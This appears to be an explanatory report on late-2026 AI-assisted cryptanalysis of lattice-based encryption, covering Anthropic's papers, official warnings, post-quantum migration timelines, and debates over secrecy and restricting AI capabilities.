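A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice-based encryption uses lattices with hundreds of dimensions and relies on problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, which is easy on paper in two dimensions but extremely hard in 500. To save space, the standard methods use structured lattices. In the simplest kind, each row in the table of numbers describing the lattice is a shifted copy of the row above, with some signs changed, so 512 numbers can replace a table of 262,144. An attacker might be able to exploit this pattern.

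One of the four papers describes how a quantum computer could, in theory, attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US government-backed standards. The review group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the standards' lowest security level. The group called this "galactic", a word computer scientists use for methods that are better in theory but need too much computation ever to run. The other three papers contain results that support the security of lattice-based encryption, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

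An attack can be an advance and still be worse than the existing ones. Suppose, for example, that the old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/4) operations and the new one takes 2^(40√*n*).

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁹⁰⁵ |
| 25,600 | 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ | 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ |
| 100,000 | 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹²⁶⁴⁹ |

The new attack outperforms the old one only on lattices far larger than anyone uses. To match the old attack at size 512, somebody would have to reduce the 40 in the new attack's exponent to about 5.7. The review group expects researchers to improve Anthropic's attack, but says it is an open question whether they could ever improve it enough to break the standards.

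The group also found that the attack gives ordinary computers no new way to break widely used lattice-based encryption and gives quantum computers no advantage against less structured lattices. Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, which relies on structured lattices, to protect about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches its network. For most of this traffic, it combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

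Confirmation was incomplete when the papers appeared. Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, as OpenAI had done with many of its manuscripts, but someone still has to check that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. If the claim covers every lattice of a certain kind and the formal statement covers only one, Lean will accept a proof that doesn't establish the claim. Anthropic said that only AI models had made this comparison, and the review group described its own statement as an initial assessment.

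### What officials said on 2 December

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ...". The statement did not name the discoveries or the systems.

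The agencies said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread threat later. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reported that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, which is a stronger reassurance than the officials gave.

The NSA used more alarming language on its own website, calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told those who run national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Later that day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's guidance and urged organisations to move as soon as possible.

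The agencies were probably referring to something other than Anthropic's four papers, though none of them had confirmed this publicly by 4 December. The NSA referred to several companies and left its recommendation of the lattice-based standards unchanged (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Prince said that Cloudflare's briefing was unrelated to Anthropic's papers. The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

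In its guidance, the NSA also suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that nobody can upgrade yet. This suggests that the NSA did not know of a fast method for finding the primes. If the computation needed for such a method grew with the cube of the key's length, moving from 2,048 to 3,072 bits would multiply the work of an attack by only 3.4, which would hardly justify the change. The evidence is weak, though, because an agency that had such a method might avoid any change in its advice that revealed it.

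The following table separates the main claims by how well the public evidence supports them as of 4 December.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The four papers pose no practical threat | Anthropic and the review group | The papers are public, though people have yet to check the proofs fully |
| Companies made discoveries that affect some encryption in use | The three agencies | Official, but without details |
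| These discoveries are separate from the four papers | Prince and the Financial Times | Unconfirmed by the agencies |
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research | The New York Times, citing unnamed people | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| An AI company has broken 2,048-bit RSA | Social media rumours | No public evidence |

### Why hurry if nothing is broken?

Part of the advice was old. In June, President Trump had ordered agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish the move by 2035. The NSA announced further measures on 1 October, before the rumours began. The recommendation itself is therefore not evidence of a breakthrough. The new parts were the added urgency and the admission that AI companies had found something.

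The urgency makes sense even without an attack, because adversaries are already copying encrypted messages that they hope to read later. Those messages are in danger if

years they must stay secret + years until the upgrade > years until an attack exists

If a hospital must keep patient records secret for 20 years and will replace its encryption in four years, any attack on its current encryption that appears within 24 years could expose some of those records. Each year earlier the hospital upgrades protects another year of records.

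Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027. It began preparing in 2019, so even a specialist company that hurries will have taken eight years if it meets the new target.

### The dispute over secrecy

Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, criticised the delay before Anthropic's announcement. He said that because the result had no immediate implications, "there was little reason to keep it secret for so long", according to The Straits Times article *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to the AI companies' silence and called the situation "a clown show".

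The best reason for the delay is that nobody could know at first that the result was harmless. Anthropic tested whether the attack could threaten widely used systems and found that it couldn't. If the attack had threatened them, early publication would have given attackers the method before anyone had a fix. The day before the agencies' statement, Prince argued that if a result threatened modern encryption, companies would have to review it very carefully and share it with critical parties first.

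Only about two weeks passed between the workshop and the papers, a reasonable time for specialists to check a surprising theorem. But Anthropic could have kept the method secret and still said what it did not affect. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the result, said publicly that it did not concern RSA. A similar statement from Anthropic would have told attackers almost nothing and would probably have stopped most of the panic.

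If a company promptly denies every false rumour, people will take its silence about a rumour as confirmation. It can reduce this problem by promising to issue short statements on a fixed schedule, only about results it has already shared with outside reviewers, and refusing to comment on anything else. The reviewers could also issue the statements themselves.

Hints are worse than silence or a clear statement. On 2 December, Prince, Cloudflare's CEO, wrote that the company had been briefed on "a big deal" but that he couldn't give all the details. *The CEO of Cloudflare Is "Vagueposting About the End of the Internet"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell by nearly 12% the next day, while Cloudflare's shares rose 15%. Anthropic's shares had also gained 15% during the earlier rumours, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Neither rise shows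 that anyone intended to move a price, but companies that profit from alarm should let an independent group describe the danger.

The agencies have a better case for withholding the details of discoveries that remain secret. Operators can follow the main advice, to replace old encryption, without knowing what the AI companies found. Without those details, though, they can't tell which systems to replace first. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the joint statement contains no specific timelines or technical requirements. The agencies could tell operators which uses of encryption are most urgent without publishing the method.

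### Restricting a capability or adapting to it

Helen Toner, who co-wrote *When AI Builds AI*, has argued against relying mainly on limiting who has dangerous AI capabilities. As a capability gets cheaper to reach, a government trying to contain it would have to control more and more people. She would treat the delay before it spreads as time for society to adapt. AISI's idea of preparation time is similar, but it assumes that defenders can use the best closed models during the delay, which requires some restriction on everyone else's access.

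A simple model shows how the two approaches work together. Suppose a capability spreads *W* months after its discovery, software makers need *r* months to confirm the danger and publish repairs, and half of the remaining machines install the repairs every *h* months. Then

$$\text{share still exposed when it spreads} = 2^{-(W-r)/h}$$

The table uses invented figures, with *r* at two months throughout.

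| Situation | *W* | *h* | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 4 months | 1 month | 25% |
| Same, with two more months from restricting access | 6 months | 1 month | 6% |
| Same as the first row, with installation twice as fast | 4 months | Half a month | 6% |
| Both improvements | 6 months | Half a month | 0.4% |
| Encryption | 4 months | 24 months | 94% |
| Encryption, with two more months | 6 months | 24 months | 89% |

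For software, a restriction can be very valuable if people use the extra time to install repairs, but machines without them will still be exposed when the restriction fails. A few extra months make little difference for encryption, because a company would have to keep a practical attack secret for years while other developers' models improved and intruders tried to steal it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions the risk of such theft, which is hard to dismiss after a year in which AI agents broke into several companies.

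Adaptation also has limits. Some hospital equipment can't be updated, and replacing it may cost more than the hospital has. Other dangers have no equivalent of a software patch. Learning that models can help beginners make a virus doesn't by itself give anyone a vaccine, so restricting access may be the most useful measure for a long time.

Some people would go further and restrict the search for attacks itself. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further cryptography research to a small team that works closely with the agency. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* cites reporting that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told his researchers to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that people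 with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack encryption, since surviving such attempts is the only reason to trust it.

The right policy probably depends on the method under attack. The remedy for RSA is already known to be replacement, so a new attack would only make that more urgent, and somebody might steal the attack. The case for a small, closely guarded team is therefore strongest for RSA. Searching for attacks on ML-KEM and the other replacements is much more valuable, because an early discovery could stop the world from spending a decade moving to a method that fails. In either case, it is useful to follow the review group's advice to combine methods that rely on different mathematics and to build systems so that operators can quickly replace any one of them.
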